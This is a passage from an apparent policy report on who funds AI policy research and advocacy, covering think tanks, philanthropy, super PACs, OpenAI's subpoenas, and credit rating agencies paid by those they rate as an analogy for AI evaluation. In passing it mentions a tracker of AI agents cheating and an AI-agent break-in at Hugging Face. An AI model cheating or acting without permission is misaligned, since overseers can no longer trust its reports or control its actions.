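In 2014 The New York Times reported that foreign governments had given tens of millions of dollars to prominent Washington research groups. Those groups were pressing American officials to adopt policies that often matched the donors' priorities. In 2017 the think tank New America parted ways with Barry Lynn, who ran its work on monopolies, and his team after Lynn praised a European antitrust fine against Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, and from Schmidt's family foundation. New America's president blamed Lynn's conduct toward colleagues, and Google denied any part in the decision. Whatever the reason, New America's other scholars had grounds to worry about criticizing a major donor.

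A change between a draft and the published version can be more revealing. The SGNL (2025) describes a Center for American Progress statement whose draft called for specific punitive consequences for Saudi Arabia. The published version only recommended that Washington "take additional steps to reassess" the relationship. The United Arab Emirates, a Saudi partner, was one of the center's top donors. Outsiders can see what changed, though editors soften drafts for many reasons.

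The Quincy Institute, which argues for a less military American foreign policy, launched a public tracker of think tank funding in 2025. Of the 50 leading foreign policy think tanks it covered, Quincy rated nine as fully transparent about their donors and 23 as partly transparent, and the other 18 disclosed nothing, according to The Truth International. Sludge's *This Testimony Is Sponsored by Lockheed Martin* (2025) reports that Pentagon contractors gave think tanks more than $34.7 million from 2019 to 2023, counting only those that name their donors. Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding in America* reports another $110 million from foreign governments and $1.5 billion from the US government, about ten times as much as the other two sources combined. Quincy extended the tracker to 75 think tanks in 2026, and about 40 percent of them disclosed no donors.

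Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found that articles on US involvement in Ukraine cited think tanks with defense industry money seven times as often as those without it. But 21 of the 27 think tanks whose donors Freeman could identify took such money, so journalists choosing among the 27 at random would have cited the funded ones three and a half times as often. The remaining factor of two could come from the industry's influence, or large think tanks may attract both donors and reporters.

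The tracker is also of limited use for AI because it covers only money from governments and Pentagon contractors. It doesn't show whether a philanthropist or an AI company pays for a think tank's work on AI.

### Philanthropy linked to effective altruism

Coefficient Giving, Epoch AI's main donor, is also a leading funder of AI policy work. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011, and it was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It has roots in the effective altruism movement. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it has given away $7 billion, mostly from the couple's fortune, and is on track to give $2 billion in 2026. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors.

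Its largest creation in AI policy is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a $55 million grant to launch it. A later grant brought the total to more than $100 million over five years, according to CSET, or about $20 million a year. For comparison, Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* lists a one-year grant to CSET of $275,000 in 2024.

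CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later became president of the RAND Corporation, a large research organization that works mainly for the US government. The foundation then gave RAND $5.5 million for fellowships and research, $10.5 million in October 2023, $6 million for a technology and security center and $2.5 million in May 2025. These four gifts total $24.5 million, and the foundation made at least one more, in July 2024.

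Matheny could spend each of the four gifts at his discretion, which makes it harder for the funder to influence any single study. But the foundation also wrote that Matheny's past work had impressed it, so it was choosing a person whose judgment it already trusted. The gifts are small compared with RAND's total income of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though they could pay for a large part of its work on AI.

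In October 2023 Politico began a series of articles by Brendan Bordelon on this network. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized the first, which reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, ran the fellowships. Its fellows worked in places that shape AI rules, including the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Department of Defense.

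Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest. One such interest was Open Philanthropy's early support for OpenAI, to which it committed $30 million in 2017, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. The money was a grant to what was then a nonprofit, so it did not earn a return as shares would.

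According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and that its fellows held varied views, according to TYT (2023). Even if both replies are true, the fellows as a group may still be more worried about AI than most people, because people with that worry are more likely to apply for a fellowship on AI policy. The placements show that the fellows had access to lawmakers, but not what they advised.

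RAND's influence is better documented. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Matheny telling an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". RAND exists to inform policy, but the executive action, President Biden's order on AI, came in the same month as the $10.5 million gift, and readers of RAND's AI work had good reason to want to know about both.

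Horizon's funding has since become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, compiled from tax filings, lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let people give to charities through an intermediary. The filings name the intermediary but not the original donor. The larger gift's stated purpose is "health", although Horizon runs a technology fellowship.

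### Company and investor money

Some industry money is easy to recognize. Trade groups such as NetChoice and Chamber of Progress speak for their member companies, so officials can discount their claims accordingly. In 2025, Meta set up political groups, including the American Technology Excellence Project, to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

The largest industry effort is Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reported that the group started with $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another major donor. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reported that the backers want to block state AI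 rules and punish lawmakers who push them. The group's policy arm, Build American AI, says it has $50 million for campaigns in favor of data centers, starting in three battleground states. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, calls Build American AI a "dark money" group because it does not have to name its donors.

Voters may not realize that an advertisement comes from the AI industry. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Some ads promoted candidates on themes unrelated to AI. One praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

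Public First, a rival network, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic has given the network's nonprofit, Public First Action, two gifts of $20 million each. Anthropic (2026) says both were for public education and policy work and cannot be used to influence elections, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first as money for a group that backs congressional candidates. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because a group that gets $20 million for education can spend more of its other donations on politics. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which is free to spend it on campaigns.

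Public First Action is partly funded by Anthropic but is not simply an arm of the company. By late June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and at most a quarter of that came from Anthropic. A second gift from Anthropic in July would have raised its share to at most 40 percent. That share is large enough for an official to ask whether the group would support a rule that Anthropic opposed. Anthropic's published proposals include independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models, which would restrict Anthropic too. They would also cost a large company less, relative to its income, than a small competitor.

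Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies and a few investors and executives gave to super PACs and dark money groups before the 2026 midterms. The center campaigns for limits on political money. The total is a reasonable measure of how much the industry spends but a poor guide to what the donors want, because it combines donors who want opposite laws.

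Spending did not buy the results that donors wanted. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost, but the winner later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Leading the Future had received no new donations in the previous quarter and that Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after protests from OpenAI's staff. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

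Leading the Future was also less open about its spending than its legal filings might suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's analysis, notes that the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

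### Libertarian and civil-rights funders

Charles Koch, an industrialist, co-founded the libertarian Cato Institute, and foundations linked to him have long supported the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. Scholars at both usually argue against new regulation, including of AI. Both institutions opposed regulation of other industries decades before frontier models existed, so AI companies' money cannot be the only reason for this position. The position may still suit AI companies that want fewer rules.

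Funders concerned with civil rights, labor and democracy have also become a major source of money. In October 2025 ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million program. Groups in this tradition concentrate on harms such as discrimination, surveillance and job losses, and some regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) and Data & Society, a research group, have appointed three residents to work on AI investment and policy "in the public interest". Much of the disagreement between the different camps is about what counts as the public interest, so the phrase is less neutral than it sounds.

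These are some of the larger sums with a documented source or recipient:

| Source | Recipient or purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Mainly Coefficient Giving | CSET, over five years | over $100 million |
| Coefficient Giving | RAND, in four gifts | $24.5 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president and others | Leading the Future, at its launch | over $100 million |
| Undisclosed in full | Build American AI's data center campaigns | $50 million |
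| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million |
| Ten foundations | Humanity AI, over five years | $500 million |

The amounts cover different periods and buy different things. A research center spends $20 million a year on salaries for people who may advise officials for decades, while a super PAC can spend the same amount on advertisements in one primary.

Funders with convictions also pay for work that reaches officials indirectly. A nonprofit close to the AI safety movement plans to spend $10 million on journalism about AI (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). Coalitions can also make one campaign look like many. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, for example, coordinates the policy work and messaging of more than 50 member organizations. If ten of them send an official similar letters, the letters may reflect one shared draft rather than ten separate judgments.

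### When AI fortunes become philanthropy

Company money and philanthropy are becoming harder to separate. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give away almost $40 billion annually. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main vehicles for this money.

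Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that the prospective donors are a collection of individuals. The distinction is fair, but these individuals share an interest in Anthropic's share price until they sell. Some of AVERI's donors may share that interest too. If a policy institute expected $10 million in Anthropic shares next year and campaigned for a strict new law that cut the share price by 30 percent, it would lose $3 million.

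Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming a "derivative of frontier AI valuations". This claim is too strong for existing grants, because donors have already converted the assets behind them into cash. Redwood Research, for instance, received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The argument is stronger for future funding, and it applies to both sides of the debate about AI regulation.

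Companies are also creating charitable funds. Bailey (2026), in *Anthropic Has Set Aside 5 Percent for the Public*, estimates that the shares Anthropic plans to put into a Public Benefit Fund would be worth about $100 billion at the valuation it was reportedly seeking. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, the OpenAI Foundation holds about $130 billion in OpenAI equity, and all but one of its board members also sit on the company's board. An independent foundation could decide that funding criticism of OpenAI is the best use of its money. Directors who also oversee OpenAI would find that decision harder.

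### The Gray Swan stake

A 2024 dispute in California shows how hard it is to separate a financial interest from a conviction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The center's lobbying arm co-sponsored state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill would have made developers hire a third-party auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance.

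Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, the testing firm that now publishes a tracker of how often AI agents cheat. Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. Three days later, Pirate Wires (2024) reported that the firm's tools "seem positioned to provide the type of auditing data the bill would require". If so, Hendrycks was promoting a law that could increase demand for the products of a company he partly owned. The lobbying arm's senior policy counsel told Pirate Wires that the center had set up the arm "partially" because Wiener had contacted them.

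Gray Swan (2024) answered within a week. It said it took no position on the bill, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and would not design products to meet the bill's auditing requirements. It also announced that Hendrycks would give up all his shares in the company "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

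The critics had identified a real conflict of interest. Gray Swan denied that it was an auditor, but this didn't fully answer them, since a developer preparing for an audit might buy security tools from a company that does no auditing. Hendrycks should have sold the shares or disclosed them prominently before the lobbying began, but he divested only after a hostile article.

There is also good evidence that money was not the main motive. Hendrycks had warned publicly about extreme risks before Gray Swan launched. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which is sympathetic to the bill, values the shares he gave up at about $20 million. Someone who supported the bill to get rich would be unlikely to give up the shares to keep supporting it. Hendrycks had advised Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, since 2023 and had also become an adviser to Scale AI by November 2024. Goldman (2024) reports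 in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that the roles paid $1 and $12 a year, without equity in either company.

Hendrycks gave up his financial interest by selling the shares, but his conviction was as strong as before. A legislator could then be more confident that he believed the bill was necessary, but would still need to know whether people who didn't share that belief found the arguments for it persuasive.

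Opponents of the bill also had interests, but these received less scrutiny. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote a Fortune article against the bill that members of Congress cited. *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* points out that neither Fortune nor the congressional statements mentioned Li's billion-dollar AI startup, which had backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a leading opponent of the bill. Li might have opposed the bill without the startup, just as Hendrycks probably would have supported it without Gray Swan. Still, readers of her article deserved the same kind of disclosure that critics demanded from Hendrycks.

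### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Questions about funding can also be a way to pressure critics. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. As part of that case, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported.

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an AI safety group that had lobbied for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency. It served two subpoenas in early August, one on Encode and one on the group's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, is its only employee. Johnston learned of the subpoena on August 19, when a roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal documents (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits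 lobbied to regulate OpenAI*).

The subpoenas asked for information about donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's Subpoenas Draw Backlash From Nonprofits in Musk Lawsuit*. Six of the seven groups had no part in the lawsuit. The seventh had filed a brief supporting Musk's side but denied any contact with him. Johnston said OpenAI had also demanded the Midas Project's communications with journalists and lawmakers.

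OpenAI defended the subpoenas as a search for conflicts of interest. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether competitors were behind the critics, and that serving papers through a sheriff was standard procedure. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary as saying the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them". Several groups, including Encode and the Midas Project, denied receiving money from Musk.

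OpenAI had some grounds for asking, because Musk owns a competing AI company and a campaign he secretly paid for would deserve less trust. Policymakers have good reason to ask any advocacy group the same question. But OpenAI could have asked each group for a sworn list of gifts from Musk, Meta and people acting for them. Demanding a group's communications with journalists and lawmakers goes much further, since handing them over would reveal the group's plans and contacts to the company it is criticizing.

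The subpoenas also burdened groups whether or not they had anything to hide. A one-person nonprofit must find a lawyer and search its records, and some groups reported that insurers had refused to cover them. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that groups saw the subpoenas, and accusations from White House AI adviser David Sacks, as an attempt to intimidate critics. Some OpenAI employees also publicly questioned the tactic. No public evidence establishes that OpenAI's leaders intended to silence anyone, but a small group deciding whether to criticize OpenAI now has to budget for a legal fight.

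OpenAI's charitable arm puts small nonprofits in a more awkward position. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 community nonprofits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The average grant, about $195,000, would be a large sum for a group the size of the Midas Project. A nonprofit might therefore hope for a grant from one organization while fearing a subpoena from another closely connected to it.

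### Do funders change minds or choose people who already agree?

Hendrycks's case suggests that a funder can change what policymakers hear without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 100 experts are evenly divided over whether to license AI developers. A foundation gives 20 supporters enough money to work on the question full-time, while the other 80 experts write about it only occasionally. Most of the detailed reports that reach Congress will now favor licensing, even though no expert has changed their opinion. Researchers call this selection, to distinguish it from influence, in which the money changes what a recipient thinks or writes.

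Disclosure and editorial independence can help when donors influence what authors write. But if donors select the authors, a think tank can publish every contract, leave its scholars entirely free and still produce reports that lean one way. An official then has to look for people the funder did not choose.

A call for proposals can select for researchers who already share the funder's view. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. It stated in advance that these countries "still have important roles to play". Researchers who suspect that these countries have almost no power over AI could apply but probably would not, so the published work will tend to assume that the countries matter.

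Convictions shape what funders support even when they have nothing to gain financially. Berger told Smith that his organization took up AI safety about ten years ago because it saw "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A funder with that view can reasonably pay for work on catastrophic risks, just as one who thinks such risks are negligible, or that regulation usually backfires, can reasonably pay for different work. Berger also argues that recent events have vindicated these early bets. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the concern about AI agents acting without permission, but a funder can be right about a danger and still pay for too narrow a range of responses to it.

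Comparing an author's position before and after a grant can help show whether the funder selected the author for existing views or changed those views. Cato's opposition to regulation and Hendrycks's alarm about AI both came before the money that critics associate with them, which points to selection. At an established institution, a funder may select a person for existing views and still change the institution's agenda. Open Philanthropy did not need to change Matheny's views on AI, but its gifts probably let him expand RAND's work on the subject.

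The best statistical evidence comes from outside AI. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and colleagues examined public comments on US federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. Long-standing agreement between donor and recipient would not by itself explain why the change followed the gift. But a company might give money to an ally that it expects to need soon, so the timing does not fully rule out the possibility that companies chose nonprofits that already agreed with them.

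Evidence about AI researchers is thinner. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined AI faculty at four leading universities. More than half of those whose funding they could determine had received money from large technology companies. They compared the industry's support for academics with the tobacco industry's past funding of research. Their count shows that the ties were common, but not that the money changed anybody's conclusions, because companies also want to fund the most productive researchers. A stronger study would follow the same researchers over time, or compare them with equally prominent colleagues who took no company money and answered the same policy question.

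Another test of independence is whether an organization publishes criticism that could hurt its own funding. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The center had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy by 2024, and Anthropic's employees may soon be among the biggest donors to AI safety work. An organization concerned mainly with its future funding would have had good reason to stay quiet, so the statement is decent evidence against the idea that groups with this background simply protect Anthropic.

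The statement is weaker evidence of independence than it first appears. Hendrycks has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and the criticism fits the Center for AI Safety's long-standing belief that companies are racing toward a catastrophe. The statement went against a possible financial interest but not a conviction. Stronger evidence would be a report from the center that a safety law it had sponsored achieved little, or one from the Cato Institute in favor of licensing AI developers.

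## What did credit rating agencies show about examiners paid by those they rate?

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and for about fifty years the borrowers have paid for most of these ratings. This is the auditee-pays arrangement, called issuer-pays in credit rating because the borrower issues the bonds that the agency rates. Researchers can check whether ratings were too generous by looking at which borrowers later defaulted. AI evaluation has no comparable record yet, so credit rating offers some of the best evidence on what happens to findings when the examined party pays.

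### How borrowers came to pay

John Moody began publishing ratings of railroad bonds in 1909 and sold them to investors in printed manuals. His company, Moody's, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), grade debt with letters. On S&P's scale, AAA is the safest grade, followed by AA, A and BBB. Anything lower is speculative, or junk. Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974.

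Selling ratings to investors had become harder because buyers could easily copy them for others. In *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, Cole and Cooley (2023) model payment by investors and payment by issuers. They conclude that payment by investors is efficient if something prevents this copying, and that otherwise agencies produce too few ratings. Charging issuers therefore solved a problem, and it let the public see ratings for free.

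In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began using ratings from approved agencies to decide how much capital brokers must hold, and other regulators wrote similar rules. Becker and Milbourn (2011) report in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that many pension and money market funds can hold only investment-grade bonds, meaning those rated BBB or better. Borrowers therefore needed good ratings even from an agency whose judgment investors doubted.

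Mortgage-backed securities made the agencies more dependent on particular clients. To create one, a bank pools thousands of home loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. A manufacturer might issue bonds once every few years, but a few investment banks arranged most of the mortgage deals and kept bringing new ones to be rated. Senator Carl Levin said in a 2010 statement that the three largest agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex financial products.

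At a hearing of the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, Phil Angelides said that Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006, more than 30 every working day (Angelides, 2010, *Opening Remarks of Chairman Phil Angelides*). The securities were worth $869 billion, and Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of them.

S&P said it regretted not foreseeing the speed and extent of the housing downturn, "like many others", according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. This is a weak defense, because house prices had fallen only about 4 percent from their peak when Moody's began its mass downgrades in July 2007, and securities with the top rating should withstand a much larger fall.

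The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report in 2011 blamed bad ratings on both poor judgment and a wish to please clients. It listed flawed computer models and a lack of resources at Moody's alongside pressure from paying clients and a "relentless drive for market share".

### How much did payment change the ratings?

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's had been charging issuers for four years when S&P started doing so in July 1974. Until then, Moody's gave the bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After the change, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

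S&P's ratings rose by about 20 percent of a category on average, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The increase lowered the borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the borrower $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy is unlikely to explain the result. The comparison doesn't show which agency was more accurate before 1974, so S&P might have been correcting ratings that were too strict. But a general correction would have raised ratings for other bonds too, and S&P raised them only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

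Being paid by the companies they rate also seems to discourage agencies from downgrading them later. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises automatically when the borrower's rating falls. Disney had one such credit line, worth $2.25 billion. A downgrade from A+ to A would have cost it nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. If an agency ignored its clients' costs, this difference would not affect its ratings.

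Agencies were 26 percent less likely to downgrade a borrower when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, with the chance of a downgrade falling from about 2.6 percent to 1.9 percent per quarter. The researchers followed the same loans over time, so fixed differences between borrowers cannot explain the result. They also found the pattern after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles. This suggests that the agencies knew about the problems and were reluctant to act.

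The bias was much larger in collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many debts and divide the claims on them into layers called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if some of the underlying debts are low quality. An agency uses a computer model to estimate how large the AAA tranche can safely be.

Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency frequently allowed larger AAA tranches than its own model supported. In an earlier draft (2009), they calculated that 84 percent of the adjustments were upward. In the fifth of CDOs with the least favorable model results, the model supported an AAA rating for an average of 42.6 percent of the CDO, but the agency allowed 69.4 percent. In a $1 billion CDO with those proportions, AAA investors would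 start losing money once losses passed $306 million, instead of $574 million.

The CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, so the analysts' judgment made the ratings less accurate, although an adjustment can be legitimate if analysts know something that the model leaves out. After accounting for the adjustments and for the agency's failure to apply its own default standard, Griffin and Tang found that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating.

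Overconfidence could also produce adjustments like these. To separate it from financial incentives, *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compared two departments of one agency. The department that rated CDOs made more favorable assumptions than the department that monitored them afterward, and the CDOs with the more favorable assumptions were more likely to lose their ratings. The departments had different financial incentives, so a general lack of skill at the agency is not enough to explain the gap.

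Owners as well as clients may influence an agency's ratings. From 2001 to 2010, two shareholders together owned about 23.5 percent of Moody's. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these shareholders had important investments. This is relevant to Irregular, the AI testing firm that may soon share a major investor with its client OpenAI.

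### When does it pay to inflate a rating?

A simple model explains why concern for its reputation does not always keep an agency honest. Suppose that inflating a rating brings an extra profit *F*, that the probability of exposure is *p*, and that exposure would cost the agency future business worth *L*. An agency that cares only about money will inflate the rating if:

*F* > *p* × *L*

For example, a bank might offer a deal that would earn the agency $500,000, but only if the agency gives it an undeserved AAA rating. Exposure would cost the agency $40 million. If the chance of exposure is 2 percent, inflating the rating has an expected cost of $800,000, so the agency should refuse. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected cost is $400,000, and the agency can expect to profit from inflating the rating.

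Suppose the bank brings 20 such deals a year and will take them all elsewhere if the agency refuses to inflate the ratings. The agency stands to gain $10 million by agreeing. If each inflated rating has its own 1 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 18 percent, and the expected cost is $7.3 million. But if only a housing crash would expose the ratings, and would expose them all at once, the chance of exposure stays at 1 percent no matter how many the agency inflates. The expected cost is still $400,000, against a gain of $10 million.

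Mortgage securities were closer to the case with a single crash, since they all depended on house prices. A crash also gives a rating agency an excuse, because its competitors will probably have made the same mistake.

Rating agencies often say that their reputation is worth more than any fee. Becker and Milbourn quote Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, as saying that "reputational capital is more important". Even a sincere concern for reputation protects investors only if bad ratings are likely to be discovered.

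The model treats an agency as having a single set of interests. But an analyst whose bonus depends on this year's deals, and who may leave before any of them fail, may want to inflate a rating even when that would be bad for the agency. Many analysts also care about being right, though, and the model leaves that out too.

### Why competition can lower quality

Many policymakers hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by studying the growth of a third agency, Fitch. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare those industries.

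Where Fitch had a larger market share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and their ratings were worse at explaining bond prices. S&P's ratings were also worse at separating risky companies from safe ones. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

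The model offers one explanation. Suppose the agency with a 2 percent chance of exposure loses half its expected future business to a new competitor. Exposure would now cost it $20 million instead of $40 million, so the expected cost of inflating a rating would fall from $800,000 to $400,000. Because that is less than the $500,000 gain, the agency would now accept the deal it used to refuse.

But the evidence from Fitch's growth is disputed. Fitch might have expanded in industries where default was already hard to predict, although Becker and Milbourn found that accounting figures predicted default just as well there. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used a different method to account for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. So it is safer to conclude that competition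 did not reliably improve ratings than that it made them worse.

Competition also allows evaluator shopping, in which the examined party chooses the examiner it expects to give the most favorable result. In a 2009 model, Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed that shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70, and each agency is equally likely to give it 65, 70 or 75. One agency's scores average 70. If the issuer consults two agencies and publishes only the higher score, the published score averages 72.2. With three agencies, it averages 73.3.

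Choosing the best of several ratings inflates scores more for complicated products, because agencies disagree more about them. If three agencies scored a product independently, and each was equally likely to give it 50, 70 or 90, choosing the highest score would raise the average from 70 to 83.3. Publishing every score would remedy this, since readers could then average them.

Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro's 2012 model includes agencies that knowingly inflate ratings and investors who take ratings at face value. In the model, two agencies can serve investors worse than one because the issuer can buy whichever ratings are flattering. Agencies are also more tempted to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors are trusting and failures are less likely.

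Banks could easily shop for ratings in the CDO market. According to Griffin and Tang's draft, the banks that designed CDOs had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. If a bank and an agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency.

It is less clear how much shopping contributed to the crisis. If a second agency refused to give a product the top grade, that product should be riskier than one that two agencies approved. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports this pattern in CDOs backed by other securities, where tranches rated by a single agency were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one.

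The second paper also found that agencies raised ratings above their model's results when a competitor had made more lenient assumptions. This suggests that agencies loosened their standards to keep the business, rather than waiting for clients to shop around. A second opinion protects investors well against a client that hides unfavorable ratings, but poorly if both agencies are trying to please the client.

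### Are ratings better when investors pay?

Some agencies still charge investors, so their ratings can be compared with those that issuers pay for. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's, which is paid by issuers, was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking borrowers from safest to riskiest. Moody's ratings still lagged after the researchers accounted for its preference for stable ratings.

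An investor-paid agency can also improve the ratings of its competitors. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that S&P's ratings became more responsive to a company's credit risk after Egan-Jones, a small agency then paid by investors, began to cover that company. In terms of the model, a competitor with no reason to please the issuer makes exposure more likely. Fitch's growth did not have this effect, perhaps because Fitch depended on the same clients as S&P.

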